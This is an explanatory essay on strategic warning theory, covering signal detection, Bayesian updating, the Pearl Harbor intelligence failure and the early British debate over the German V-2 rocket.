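# Signals, noise and technological surprise: strategic warning theory from Pearl Harbor to AI

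## Signals, noise and the terms of warning theory

Strategic warning theory is the study of why governments fail to foresee attacks and other major changes, and what they could do about it. Historians and political scientists built it mostly from cases of surprise attack. Its founding book is Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* (1962), about Japan's attack on the American fleet in Hawaii in December 1941. Later writers applied its ideas to new weapons and technologies, and recently to artificial intelligence.

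Wohlstetter (1912–2007) was a historian of military intelligence at the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organisation with close ties to the US military. She worked there from 1948 to 1965 and remained a consultant until 2002. The Pentagon at first treated her manuscript as classified, and for a while she could not read her own research, according to RAND's *Roberta Wohlstetter* (2019). The Pentagon soon relented, and the book won the Bancroft Prize, an award for historical writing, in 1963. Intelligence officers came to call the difficulty she described "the Roberta Wohlstetter Problem", according to Robert Zarate's introduction to *Nuclear Heuristics* (2009), a selection of papers by her and her husband, the nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter.

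She argued that American officials in 1941 already held many pieces of evidence pointing towards a Japanese attack. The pieces were scattered across several agencies, among a much larger mass of evidence that pointed elsewhere, and nobody at the centre put them together. In her view, they look like plain warnings today only because we now know what came next.

This answered two older explanations, that commanders in the Pacific had been criminally negligent and that the president had plotted to let the attack happen. The New York Sun's obituary, *Roberta Wohlstetter, 94, Defense Analyst*, sums up her verdict as "organizational ineptitude", which is harsher than her argument warrants. She held that there was "a good deal of evidence available to support all the wrong interpretations", and if that is right, competent people could have misread it too.

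### Two kinds of evidence and two kinds of warning

In warning theory, a signal is evidence that points to the event that actually follows. Noise is evidence that is irrelevant, misleading or consistent with other outcomes. Analysts have to separate the two, but they cannot do so with certainty until the event has happened, because what counts as a signal depends on which event follows. They can, however, choose indicators, which are observable developments that they agree in advance to treat as signs that an event is becoming more likely.

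Tactical warning is notice that a particular attack or event is about to happen or has begun. Strategic warning is notice that a major threat or change is coming, early enough for leaders to prepare. In *Strategic Warning*, the CIA analyst Jack Davis (2003) compares strategic warning to the position of a homeowner who cannot know which night a burglar will come but can still fit better locks, lights and an alarm. Davis thinks governments will never eliminate tactical surprise, and he cites intelligence scholars who argue that a prepared government without tactical warning limits the damage from an attack better than an unprepared government with it.

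Judging whether a warning came early enough requires deciding when warning time begins. In a 1979 paper on nuclear proliferation, Wohlstetter, Wohlstetter and Gregory Jones start it when an observer can reliably tell the signal from the noise. They were worried about civilian stocks of plutonium. Inspectors might watch such a stock for years without learning what its owner intended. If the military purpose became unmistakable only when the owner was days from finishing a bomb, the warning time would be just those days, despite the years of evidence.

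### Where the vocabulary comes from

The terms "signal" and "noise" come from radio and radar. A radar receiver's voltage fluctuates whether or not an aircraft is in the beam, so somebody has to decide whether a given bump is an echo. J. I. Marcum of RAND treated this problem statistically in two papers of 1947 and 1948. As Fehlner describes them, the papers expressed the probability of detecting an echo as a function of the signal-to-noise ratio, the strength of the echo relative to the background. Wohlstetter arrived at RAND in 1948 and could plausibly have borrowed the terms from this work, though the timing doesn't prove it.

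The general theory took shape at the University of Michigan's Electronic Defense Group, according to Acoustics Today (2021). Two members of the group and a third author wrote the clearest statement of the problem, *The theory of signal detectability* (Peterson, Birdsall and Fox, 1954). In it, an observer watches a voltage for a fixed interval and must then say whether its source is noise alone or a signal plus noise. The paper shows that the best receiver computes the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observed voltage if a signal is present divided by its probability if there is only noise. Psychologists applied the theory to human perception, and radiologists applied it to reading X-rays.

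*Use of Signal Detection Theory as a Tool for Enhancing Performance* (McClelland, 2011) is the clearest guide for intelligence work. On every occasion the event is either coming or not, and the analyst either raises an alarm or stays quiet. An alarm before a real event is a hit, and silence before one is a miss. The hit rate is the share of real events for which the warning system raises an alarm. The false alarm rate is the share of occasions without an event on which the system raises an alarm anyway. This is easily confused with the share of alarms that turn out false, which is often much larger. The base rate is how often the event happens, before anyone considers particular evidence.

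Evidence varies in strength, but analysts either issue a warning or do not, so there has to be an alarm threshold, the strength of evidence at which they issue one. Suppose someone ranks all past occasions by how alarming the evidence looked at the time. The occasions that preceded real events will tend to rank higher than the harmless ones, but the two groups overlap, because some harmless episodes look alarming and some real attacks are preceded by weak evidence. The threshold is a line across this ranking, with an alarm for everything above it. Lowering the line within the overlap keeps every earlier alarm and adds new ones from both groups, so the hit rate and the false alarm rate both rise.

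An agency can raise its hit rate without raising its false alarm rate only by distinguishing attacks from non-attacks more clearly, with better evidence or better reading of it. Signal detection theory measures this separation as $d' = z(H) - z(F)$, where $H$ is the hit rate, $F$ is the false alarm rate, and $z$ converts each rate into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. In the textbook case of two equal bell curves, moving the threshold changes $H$ and $F$ but not $d'$. An agency that catches more attacks after a reform may therefore just be raising more alarms, without having become any better at telling attacks from non-attacks.

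Thresholds seem to move after a disaster. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two missiles into the USS Stark in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. The crew had tracked the aircraft but had not judged it hostile. Fourteen months later, in the same waters, the crew of the USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. McClelland reads the second event as partly a consequence of the first, and sees the same shift from the missed attacks of 11 September 2001 to the false alarm over Iraqi weapons of mass destruction. Two pairs of events picked in hindsight are weak evidence for that. Laboratory evidence is stronger, because people in numerous experiments shifted their thresholds when the experimenters changed the relative penalties for misses and false alarms.

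### Bayes' rule

How much an alarm, or any other piece of evidence, should change a person's mind depends on the base rate too. Bayes' rule gives the exact relation:

$$P(A\mid E)=\frac{P(E\mid A)\,P(A)}{P(E\mid A)\,P(A)+P(E\mid \text{not }A)\,P(\text{not }A)}$$

Here $A$ is the claim that the event is coming and $E$ is the evidence. $P(A)$, the prior, is the probability of the event before the evidence arrives, and the base rate is the natural starting point for it. $P(\text{not }A)$ is the probability that there will be no event. $P(E\mid A)$ is the probability of this evidence if the event is coming, and $P(E\mid\text{not }A)$ is its probability if the event is not coming. The result, $P(A\mid E)$, is the probability of the event given the evidence.

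If $E$ is "the alarm has sounded", then $P(E\mid A)$ is the hit rate and $P(E\mid\text{not }A)$ is the false alarm rate. When the event is very rare, $P(A)$ is tiny and the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first, so most alarms are false even when the system is good. McClelland gives the example of an airport, where only a minute fraction of passengers are terrorists.

An analyst can also apply the rule to one report after another, using each result as the prior for the next. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, a decision-analysis paper that revisits Pearl Harbor, models an analyst who does this and must choose after each observation between alerting a superior and waiting to learn more. The model allows for correlated signals, which matters because ten reports that all trace back to one diplomat provide little more evidence than one.

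Intelligence services adopted the vocabulary of signal detection theory far more readily than its method. The US National Academies observed in 2011 that American intelligence had made limited use of the theory and of probability theory generally. Vague language is one obstacle. McClelland searched several years of unclassified National Intelligence Estimates, the most authoritative assessments that American agencies produce, and found few of the defined probability words and a great many uses of "could", which no later event can prove wrong. Another obstacle is that historians write about surprises, in which the event by definition occurred, so their accounts provide no information about the false alarm rate. The hit and false alarm rates of real warning systems are therefore mostly unknown, and the theory is more useful for reasoning about them than for measuring them.

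### Noise that means something

In engineering, noise is whatever we perceive that carries no information and tends to obscure what does (Steiglitz, *What's Wrong with Analog?*). Hiss on a telephone line is an example, and a listener can often hear past it by listening for longer, since random fluctuations average out.

Wohlstetter's noise differs from the engineer's, and much of the theory depends on the difference. The reports that hid the signals in 1941 were largely intelligible evidence for other hypotheses, such as a Japanese move south or into Siberia, and the move south did happen. *Putting noise in its place* (Morgan, 2020), a letter about physics, defines noise as "information out of place", which fits Wohlstetter's usage better than the engineer's definition does. Such noise does not average out as more of it is collected. Ten more sound reports of a southward advance would have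 made that hypothesis look even stronger. An adversary can also create this kind of noise deliberately, for instance by disguising an invasion as an exercise.

Bayes' rule makes the contrast between the engineer's noise and Wohlstetter's precise. The engineer's noise is evidence that is equally probable whether or not the event is coming, so it leaves the estimate unchanged. Wohlstetter's noise also includes evidence that is more probable under a rival hypothesis, which moves a rational observer away from the truth.

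What counts as noise therefore depends on what the observer expects. An analyst watching for an attack on Siberia will dismiss a report about Hawaii as a distraction. The economist Thomas Schelling, in his foreword to Wohlstetter's book, saw "a poverty of expectations" as the main danger, meaning a fixation on the few dangers that are familiar. In terms of the rule, such an observer starts with $P(A)$ close to zero, so even strong evidence moves the estimate very little. An observer who has never thought of $A$ is worse off, because they have no hypothesis for the evidence to support.

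A weakness of this account is that a historian with access to the files can find something that pointed to almost any event, and so can describe almost any surprise as signals lost in noise. The description has content only if it also claims that these items were usable signals, meaning that, given what people knew at the time, they were appreciably more probable if the event was coming than if it was not.

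### Technological surprise

New technologies arrive more gradually than attacks and can surprise people in more ways. A technological surprise is a technology whose existence, timing, performance or use overturns what decision makers had planned on. *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, a paper by Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026) from Stanford's Hoover Institution, sorts such surprises by the stage in a technology's life at which they occur.

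The rarest kind of surprise is emergence, a discovery that overturns accepted science. Their examples include prions, infectious proteins whose discovery in 1982 contradicted the view that anything infectious must carry DNA or RNA. Surprise can also lie in the timing, when an expected technology arrives sooner than people thought it would. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, years before American intelligence thought it likely. A third kind is application, when people use a technology in an unexpected way. Manufacturers sold small quadcopter drones for photography, and soldiers in Ukraine used them to spot for artillery and drop grenades. A fourth is diffusion, when the surprise is how fast and how widely people adopt a technology. Facebook began as a way for students to keep in touch and within a decade was a source of news in many countries. The last kind is a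 technology's later effects, which may take decades to appear, as the cancers from asbestos did, or may depend on other inventions, as the internet's reach depended on cheap computers and smartphones.

Noise makes emergence hard to detect. Langan Riekhof and Lin point out that a true breakthrough is hard to tell from an error when it is first announced, and that many announced breakthroughs are hype. Their scheme has no separate heading for performance, although a familiar technology that suddenly works far better than planners had allowed for can upset plans as badly as a new one.

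Their definition of a *strategic* technological surprise also requires that the development call for a major response, and they concede that this leaves the label partly to policymakers' discretion. This makes warnings harder to judge, because a government could avoid the label by doing nothing. Their requirement that the surprised party be a decision maker is more useful. Under it, a development can be well known to every specialist in the field and still count as a surprise, and leaders can be surprised by something their own advisers had warned them about.

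### Three failures

That last possibility shows that "they were surprised" can describe different kinds of failure. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, a US Army War College publication, uses the strategist Thomas Mahnken's four steps from evidence to action. A government collects the evidence or misses it; analysts interpret it; decision makers receive the interpretation and choose whether to act; and those who act may do the right thing or the wrong one. Leaving aside wrong action, the process can fail at any of the first three steps.

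In the first kind of failure, there was no evidence. Either nobody collected a signal or there was none to collect, perhaps because the other side had not yet decided what to do. In the second, analysts had the evidence but misread it, which is how Wohlstetter explains Pearl Harbor. In the third, somebody gave a correct warning and the people with the power to act did not act on it. Often they discounted the warning, meaning that they received it but gave it too little weight. But leaders may also believe a warning and still find the precautions too expensive.

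Davis puts the attacks of 11 September 2001 under this last description. On his reading of the public record, intelligence agencies said clearly and often in the preceding months that the likelihood of a major al-Qaeda attack inside the United States was high and rising. Many responsible officials were convinced, but protective measures to match the threat did not follow. He mentions the term "inconvenient warning" for such cases. Davis was writing for the CIA's own centre for the study of analysis, and an account in which analysts warned and politicians failed to act favours the agency. But he allows for hindsight, holds intelligence partly responsible for the failure to prepare, and does not dispute that the attack was a *tactical* surprise. Zarate treats the same attacks as a revival of the Roberta Wohlstetter Problem, in which evidence is misread. The two accounts are compatible, since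 Davis's concerns the general threat and Zarate's the particular plot.

The distinction matters because the failures need different remedies, and a remedy for one can make another worse. Collecting more intelligence helps when there was no evidence, but when analysts are already misreading what they have, it may only give them more to search through. Neither more evidence nor better analysis will do much when a leader already believes the warning but won't pay for the precautions. Lowering the alarm threshold could make matters worse in that case, because officials who remember false alarms are slower to act on the next one.

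## How warnings were lost before Pearl Harbor in 1941

On the morning of 7 December 1941, some 350 aircraft from six Japanese carriers attacked the American Pacific Fleet at its base on Oahu, Hawaii, and killed about 2,400 people. Officials in Washington had expected war with Japan for weeks, and a few of them had been reading Japan's diplomatic messages for more than a year. Wohlstetter argues that they misread evidence they already had. Whether she was right depends on what the evidence was, who held it and what else it could reasonably have meant at the time.

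### The signals in order

In 1940 US Army codebreakers solved Purple, the machine cipher that Japan used for its most important diplomatic messages. Americans called the intelligence from these and other decoded diplomatic messages "Magic". Its readers were the president, the secretaries of state, war and the navy, and a few senior officers. Admiral Husband Kimmel, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, and Lieutenant General Walter Short, who commanded the Army in Hawaii, were not among them. In November 1941 the readers saw the Japanese Foreign Ministry give its negotiators in Washington a deadline of the 25th, then extend it to the 29th and add that things would happen automatically after that. In early December they saw it order embassies and consulates to destroy their codes. They correctly concluded that war was close. But the messages did not identify Pearl Harbor as a target. The ministry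 would have sent the same ones before an attack on Malaya or the Philippines, both of which Japan attacked within hours of Pearl Harbor.

One decoded message did concern Hawaii. On 24 September the ministry asked its consul in Honolulu to divide Pearl Harbor into five areas, report which warships lay in each, and mention any that were moored side by side. Army codebreakers translated the request on 9 October, but nobody sent it to Kimmel or Short. Officers in Washington thought the areas might be a way to shorten routine reports, since Japanese consulates also reported on shipping at Manila, Panama and the American west coast. They also thought the information might be meant for saboteurs or submarines. In hindsight, the question about ships moored side by side looks like planning for a torpedo attack, because the outer ship shields the inner one.

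The "winds" code became the most famous of the signals, though it was among the weakest. *West Wind Clear*, a US National Security Agency history (Hanyok and Mowry, 2008), traces it to instructions that Japan's Foreign Ministry sent to its diplomats on 19 November. If a crisis cut normal communications, they were to listen for a false weather report in Japanese news broadcasts. "East wind rain" would refer to the United States, "north wind cloudy" to the Soviet Union and "west wind clear" to Britain. American monitors intercepted the instructions and began listening for the phrases. Captain Laurance Safford, who had founded the Navy's codebreaking unit, later testified that the Navy had heard the signal days before the attack and that officials had hidden this. Two wartime inquiries accepted that an intercept existed. But according to Hanyok and Mowry, the surviving monitoring records show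 that Japan broadcast the signal only on 7 December, and used the phrase for Britain. Even "east wind rain" would have meant only that relations with the United States were "in danger", and would not have given the place or date of an attack.

On 27 November the Navy Department sent Kimmel a dispatch that opened with an instruction to consider it a war warning. It listed the Philippines, Thailand, the Kra Peninsula (the neck of land north of Malaya) and possibly Borneo as likely objectives, but not Hawaii. The Army told Short the same day that hostile action was possible at any moment, but also that he should not alarm civilians and that Japan should commit the first overt act. Short concluded that the main danger was sabotage by Hawaii's Japanese residents. He parked his aircraft close together so that sentries could guard them, which made them easy targets from the air. He reported this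 to Washington, and nobody corrected him.

The last signals came on the morning of the attack. At about 6:45 the destroyer USS Ward attacked a small submarine off the harbour entrance. According to Navy Secretary Frank Knox's report, printed by the Joint Committee on Pearl Harbor Attack, the crew believed their depth charges had succeeded. Staff officers had seen many false submarine contacts, so they asked for confirmation. Just after seven, two Army privates at a radar station in the north of Oahu saw an unusually large echo more than 130 miles out. The lieutenant on duty at the information centre knew that American B-17 bombers were due from California on roughly that bearing, and told the privates not to worry. The Army and Navy had not told each other about these contacts when the first bombs fell at 7:55.

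### Why the pieces stayed apart

Much of the competing evidence was true, and some of it concerned more urgent matters. Germany had invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, which gave Japan an opportunity in Siberia. In the Atlantic, American destroyers were already fighting German submarines, and one destroyer sank on 31 October with over a hundred of its crew. In Wohlstetter's account, officials also had reports that pointed to a Japanese attack on Siberia, the Panama Canal or the Philippines. Large Japanese convoys were moving south, and an officer who followed the strongest evidence would have focused on them.

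Earlier alarms made new ones easier to discount. Short's predecessor put Hawaii on full alert in June 1940 and kept it there for weeks. Washington sent further warnings in July and October 1941, and no attack on Hawaii followed either one. In his foreword, Schelling listed an alarm that has "gone off so often it has been disconnected" as one contributor to surprise. The officers who doubted the Ward's report were judging it by how often such reports had been false, and on most mornings they would have been right to doubt it.

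Secrecy made it hard to put the evidence together. If Japan had learned that Americans were reading Purple, it would have changed the cipher, so officials had good reason to limit the number of readers. Couriers carried Magic in locked pouches, waited while each official read it and then took it away, which made it hard for anyone to compare October's messages with December's. The head of Navy war planning, Rear Admiral Richmond Turner, wrongly believed that Kimmel was receiving Magic himself. The messages therefore went to officials in Washington who knew little about conditions in Hawaii, and not to the commanders there, who knew their own weaknesses.

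Japan also worked hard to hide the fleet, and *Catching the Fox Unaware* (Hanyok, 2008) gives the most detailed account of how. For decades the Japanese navy had practised a defensive war in which its carriers waited near home for the American fleet to cross the Pacific. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto reversed the plan in January 1941, and in April the navy grouped its carriers under a single command. American radio intelligence came across that command's name on 3 November but could not tell what it was. The Japanese navy changed its radio call signs on 1 November, and from 5 November it hid the real addressees of its messages inside the encrypted text. It kept foreign observers away from the training areas and did not tell most crews their target until 22 November. The fleet kept radio silence at sea and Japan sent deceptive transmissions, so American stations continued to place the carriers'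 call signs in Japanese home waters.

This deception worked because it matched what the Americans expected. On 2 December Kimmel's intelligence officer, Commander Edwin Layton, told him that he did not know where some of the carriers were. Kimmel asked, half joking, whether they could be rounding Diamond Head, the headland near Honolulu, without his knowing. Layton had a precedent that seemed reassuring. The carriers had also dropped out of radio traffic in July, when Japan moved into southern Indochina, and the Navy had concluded that they were at home. Hanyok shows that two of them had in fact sailed south towards Formosa (now Taiwan) under radio silence. Layton and Joseph Rochefort, who ran the Navy's radio intelligence centre in Hawaii, both denied after the war that radio deception had fooled them. Some writers question whether the fleet kept silent at all. Villa and Wilford argue in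 *Warning at Pearl Harbor* that historians should take seriously the reports of a radio officer on the liner Lurline, who believed he was hearing the fleet. Hanyok considers the wider claim that the Americans tracked the fleet to be thoroughly refuted.

People also looked where they expected a threat. When talks with Japan broke off in late November, Secretary of War Henry Stimson worried about the Japanese-held Mandated Islands, south-west of Hawaii. According to the National Archives' *Prologue to Pearl Harbor* (2018), his diary records a plan to send two bombers to photograph them. On 7 December the Navy's dawn patrol flew south, where Kimmel had reason to suspect an attack, and found nothing because the Japanese carriers were to the north.

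In March 1941 two commanders in Hawaii, Major General Frederick Martin and Rear Admiral Patrick Bellinger, considered an air raid on the islands in a joint estimate. They thought it possible that a fast Japanese raiding force would arrive without any warning from intelligence. In August Martin added that a successful defence would have to find the carriers before they launched their aircraft. The idea had little influence on daily decisions, and Schelling's phrase "a poverty of expectations" fits this neglect. He describes how planners who have not seriously considered a contingency find it strange, mistake the strangeness for improbability, and then see no reason to consider it. He also thought that Americans had overlooked how "a fine deterrent can make a superb target". Washington had kept the fleet in Hawaii to discourage a Japanese advance southward, which gave a Japanese admiral planning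 that advance a strong reason to destroy it.

### The torpedo that was not supposed to work

Besides misjudging Japan's intentions, the Navy relied on a technical assumption about torpedoes that Japanese engineers were making obsolete. A torpedo dropped from an aircraft plunges deep before it rises to running depth, and Pearl Harbor is only about 45 feet deep. On 15 February 1941 the chief of naval operations, Admiral Harold Stark, wrote to Kimmel about nets to protect ships from such torpedoes. In the letter, Navy Department's *Exhibit No. 17 (Hart Inquiry)* (1941), he put the minimum depth for a successful drop at 75 feet, with 150 feet desirable, and thought the shallow water limited the need for nets. The admiral in charge of the naval district recommended against them, and Kimmel agreed to do without them until someone developed a lighter kind.

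Three months before Stark wrote, a British raid had made the question urgent. On the night of 11 November 1940, biplanes from a single carrier torpedoed three Italian battleships in the harbour of Taranto. Stark noted that the water there was 14 to 15 fathoms (84 to 90 feet) deep, so the raid seemed to fit his rule. The rule was harder to square with another example in his letter, in which the French at Dakar, in West Africa, had put double nets around the battleship Richelieu although the water was very shallow. They had good reason to, because British aircraft had attacked the ship with torpedoes in July 1940 where the charted depth was only seven fathoms (42 feet).

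The Navy corrected itself on 13 June in *Exhibit No. 19 (Hart Inquiry)* (1941), a letter to the naval districts with a copy to Kimmel. In it, Rear Admiral Royal Ingersoll reported that American and British torpedoes had made good runs after initial dives of much less than 75 feet, so no anchored ship could count on shallow water for safety. But he added that an attack was much more likely in ten fathoms or more. Pearl Harbor was seven and a half fathoms deep, so a reader there could still feel reassured. Both letters also based their estimates of what Japan could do on American and British torpedoes.

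Japan's engineers had the same difficulty at first. The Pearl Harbor Aviation Museum's *Thunderfish in the Sky* (2015) reconstructs how they overcame it. During practice drops in the summer of 1941, the torpedoes still plunged about 20 metres even when pilots flew dangerously low and slow. A torpedo's horizontal rudders can pull its nose up only if it enters the water upright. If it has rolled onto its side, they steer it left or right, and if it is upside down, they drive it deeper. The engineers used a gyroscope to move two small side fins, like the ailerons on an aircraft's wings, which kept the torpedo from rolling as it fell. Wooden covers gave the fins thirty times the area during the fall and broke off on impact. With the torpedo reliably upright, its rudders could be set to steer it upward from the moment it struck the water.

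Navy Times' *The Ordnance That Made the Attack on Pearl Harbor So Devastating* (2024) gives equal credit to the larger wooden tail fins. The museum's account is more persuasive, because the Japanese had used tail fins since about 1937 and torpedoes fitted with them had still hit the bottom. It also shows how late the solution came. The depth of the torpedoes' plunge decreased to about 12 metres in September and mostly to 10 by early November. In the last trial, three crews each dropped one torpedo, and one stuck in the mud. Only half of the hundred or so torpedoes were ready when the fleet left for its assembly point. The carrier Akagi waited for the rest and arrived with them on 24 November, two days before the fleet sailed for Hawaii.

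American officers knew about aerial torpedoes, but the weapon's performance surprised them because they misjudged how well Japan could make one work in 45 feet of water. No spy could have reported the finished weapon in the spring, because it did not yet exist. But Ingersoll's letter and the attack at Dakar were enough to show that the 75-foot rule was unsafe, and nets or barrage balloons would have been useful whatever the Japanese engineers achieved.

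### Hindsight

Wohlstetter (1965), in *Cuba and Pearl Harbor*, compares the historian of a surprise to someone who reads the last page of a detective story first and then easily picks out the clues. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured this effect ten years later. He gave people a short account of an unfamiliar episode, such as the war of 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and listed four possible outcomes. He told one group nothing about the result and told each of four other groups that a different one of these outcomes had happened. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the facts in the account.

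People who had not been told a result put the chance of a British victory at about 34 per cent on average, while those told that the British had won put it at 57 per cent. Being told that the Gurkhas had won raised the estimate for that outcome from 21 to 38 per cent. The groups were told contradictory results, so most of them were told a false one, and the higher figures cannot reflect real knowledge of what was likely. Hearing an outcome also changed which facts in the account Fischhoff's participants considered relevant, or, in the terms of warning theory, what they counted as signal. In later experiments he asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the result, and they could not fully do it.

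More recent work complicates that last finding. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants gave the actual outcome a probability of about 61 per cent under hindsight instructions and 50 per cent under foresight instructions, the classic effect. But people who answered first in hindsight and were then told to judge in foresight lowered their estimates by about ten points, so they could largely correct themselves. *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* separates the parts of the bias. Its participants misremembered their own forecasts as closer to the result, yet rated the result as less foreseeable and less inevitable than they had beforehand.

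The experiments give good reason to distrust anyone who finds the signals of 1941 obvious, but they cannot show how strong those signals were. Judging their strength requires estimating what a careful analyst could have inferred from them.

### A reconstruction in probabilities

*Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, by David Blum and Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, imagines an analyst in the Navy's War Plans Division who, from 27 November, tries to work out where Japan's carriers are going. The model allows six targets, each with immediate or delayed orders, and takes its starting probabilities from American documents of the time. Blum and Paté-Cornell then update these probabilities using the breakdown of the talks and a report that two Japanese task forces were forming. The probability that the target is Manila Bay rises from 55 to 85.5 per cent, and the probability that it is Oahu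 rises from 6 to 9.5 per cent. On these figures, the carriers' next target was almost certainly American, but the Navy's real analysts kept naming Thailand, Malaya or the Dutch East Indies.

To model the fleet's movements, Blum and Paté-Cornell divide the Pacific into triangles and let the carriers move between them in half-day steps, favouring routes towards their target. The carriers start at the Japanese port of Sasebo, based on a cable of 26 November. At every step the analyst hears nothing from them, which is evidence about their location because silence is more probable in some places than in others. Blum and Paté-Cornell give silence a probability of 0.8 if the carriers are in home waters or the open ocean, 0.5 near most targets, and 0.2 near the Mandated Islands or China, where American analysts expected a lot of radio traffic. They also allow for the chance that the listening stations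 were not working properly. As the silence continues, an imminent attack on Manila becomes less probable and an attack on Oahu slowly becomes more probable.

It never becomes probable, though. On 6 December the analyst still puts the chance of an attack on Oahu within the next week at only 2.5 per cent. Yet the model produces an alert for Oahu on 2 December, because of the costs that Blum and Paté-Cornell assign. Leaving aside the timing, the rule is to warn when

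$$p \times C_{\text{miss}} > C_{\text{alert}}$$

where $p$ is the probability of an attack too soon for a later warning to help, $C_{\text{miss}}$ is the cost of being caught unprepared and $C_{\text{alert}}$ is the cost of the precautions. They set the first cost at 1 and the second at 0.00001 for Oahu, so a chance of one in 100,000 is enough. The date follows largely from geography, since the carriers needed at least four and a half days to reach Hawaii and the defenders needed two days' notice.

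Figures like these made an alert almost inevitable, and Blum and Paté-Cornell admit that only their own "sense of history" supports them. They also treat every alert as at worst premature, because war was coming anyway. This overlooks that repeated alarms make the next one less credible. They assume that the analyst heard nothing from the carriers after 26 November, but by Hanyok's account American stations were still plotting carrier call signs in Japanese home waters in early December. An analyst who trusted those bearings would have become *more* confident that the carriers were at home. Their analysis is still useful as a point about method. The Navy's analysts asked which attack was most likely, but a commander with a fleet at anchor also needed to know which unlikely attack would do the most damage.

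### Kahn's objection

David Kahn, a historian of codebreaking, argued in *The Intelligence Failures of Pearl Harbor* (1991) that Wohlstetter had misdescribed the problem, because no message the Americans decoded before the attack named Pearl Harbor as a target. The Japanese navy did not tell Japan's diplomats its plan, so the plan did not appear in the diplomatic messages that the Americans could read. On this view there was no signal of the attack for noise to hide, and the remedy would have been more spies, more reconnaissance and better codebreaking. The political scientist Ariel Levite had made a similar argument in the 1980s by comparing Pearl Harbor with the battle of Midway, and Richard Betts had disputed the comparison.

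The state of American naval codebreaking supports Kahn. According to Hanyok, after a year's work codebreakers had recovered the meanings of only about a tenth of the groups in the Japanese fleet's main code, mostly digits and stock phrases. Before the attack, the Americans had intercepted naval messages containing substantial detail about the planning of the strike, but they did not read them until 1945 and 1946. They possessed the signals in a sense, but could not use them for warning.

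Kahn is therefore largely right about the target. The berth request is the best candidate for a usable signal about it, though a modest one. Suppose an analyst began with Blum and Paté-Cornell's 9.5 per cent probability for Oahu and judged the request three times as likely if Japan was planning an attack there as if it was not. Bayes' rule would raise the probability to about 24 per cent, with Manila still well ahead. That would have been a strong argument for searching the sea to the north, though not a prediction of the attack. Much of Wohlstetter's theory survives in this weaker form. Officials had evidence that should have made them take Hawaii more seriously, but they could not have known from it that the attack was coming.

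Her account fits the last hour even better. American officers had real signals in the submarine and the radar echo, but explained each away for sensible reasons. The signals came too late to save the fleet from attack, though with an hour's notice the defenders would have brought more guns and fighters into action. Her account of divided knowledge also holds. The Department of Defense's *Dorn Report on Kimmel and Short* (1995) concluded that responsibility for the disaster should be broadly shared and not fall on the two commanders alone.

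### Acting on ambiguous warning

Wohlstetter thought that the signals would have remained ambiguous even with better analysis. She ended her book by arguing that no source, including codebreaking, would ever provide certainty, and that "our plans must work without it". In 1965 she developed the point by comparing Pearl Harbor with the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. American officials had underestimated the risks that Japan would take in 1941, and they also underestimated the risks that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev would take when he put nuclear missiles in Cuba. In 1962, however, reconnaissance aircraft photographed the missile sites before all of them were ready, and President Kennedy chose a naval blockade, which he could tighten or relax as he learned more.

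Wohlstetter concluded that "the problem of warning is inseparable from the problem of decision". She argued that a government should prepare a wider range of responses, including some that suit doubtful evidence and do little harm if the alarm is false. Short had three levels of alert and chose the one against sabotage, which left his aircraft more exposed to an air raid. Kimmel had too few patrol planes to search in every direction for weeks. But he and Short could have dispersed the fighters, kept the radar stations running all day and sent the few available patrol planes north, where the ocean was emptiest and the raiding force described by Martin and Bellinger could have hidden most easily.

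## British disbelief in the German V-2 rocket, 1939–1944

The V-2, which its German designers called the A-4, was the first long-range ballistic missile. It carried a warhead of just under a ton about 200 miles, and no gun or fighter could stop it. The first one to hit Britain killed three people in Chiswick, west London, on 8 September 1944. British intelligence had received its first report of German work on large rockets almost five years earlier. For much of 1943 and 1944, British scientists and ministers argued about whether the rocket existed and how big it was. Their task was harder than that of the US Navy, which had underestimated a familiar weapon in 1941, because they were judging a weapon that they did not know how to build.

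### The evidence up to June 1943

Soon after the war began, the British naval attaché in Oslo received an anonymous letter offering a report on German weapons. If the British wanted it, they were to change the opening words of a German-language news broadcast. They did, and the report arrived in November 1939. It described two kinds of radar, glider bombs, rockets and an experimental station at Peenemünde, on the Baltic coast. Basil Collier tells the story in *The Threat From Long-Range Weapons*, a chapter of his official history of Britain's home defence (1957). Many officials suspected that the Germans had planted the report, because they doubted that one man could know so much.

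R. V. Jones, the physicist who ran scientific intelligence at the Air Ministry, decided to trust the report. In a 1947 lecture, *Scientific Intelligence*, he said it had helped him work out a German bombing aid in advance, so the British could jam it on the first night the Germans relied on it. But London heard practically nothing more about the rockets for three years. Collier thinks the intelligence services could have found out more if they had thought the matter important, but they had more urgent problems.

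In December 1942 an agent sent the first of three reports of rocket trials on the Baltic coast, and other informants soon linked the trials to Peenemünde. In March 1943 a captured German general mentioned the rocket to another in a room the British had bugged, according to Walker's (1967) review of David Irving's *The Mare's Nest* in a CIA journal. In June construction workers from Luxembourg smuggled out a report and sketch map of the site, which the Military Intelligence Museum's *1943 Operation Hydra* treats as a breakthrough. Jones used them to find rockets on aerial photographs of the site that looked about 38 feet long.

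The War Office had already raised the alarm in April by circulating a paper on the rocket to the Chiefs of Staff. On their recommendation, Duncan Sandys, a junior minister at the Ministry of Supply, took charge of an inquiry. Jones thought this premature. He compared an intelligence officer to a watchdog, which must not bark so early that its master stops listening. He argued that nobody yet knew enough to design countermeasures, so the right course was to look for more facts.

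### How the rocket came to weigh 80 tons

The informants' estimates of the warhead's weight ranged from ten tons to a quarter of a ton or less, so Sandys asked British rocket experts what was physically possible. Jones reconstructs their reasoning in *The Scientific Intelligencer* (1956).

The only practicable rockets the British experts knew burned cordite, a solid propellant, inside a steel case. The case was also the combustion chamber, so all of it had to be thick enough to withstand the pressure of the burning gas. At best, the steel weighed as much as the cordite. The experts used this ratio to estimate that a rocket the size of the object in the photographs would weigh about 80 tons. A missile with so much dead weight would be pointless without a large warhead, so they inferred one of about ten tons.

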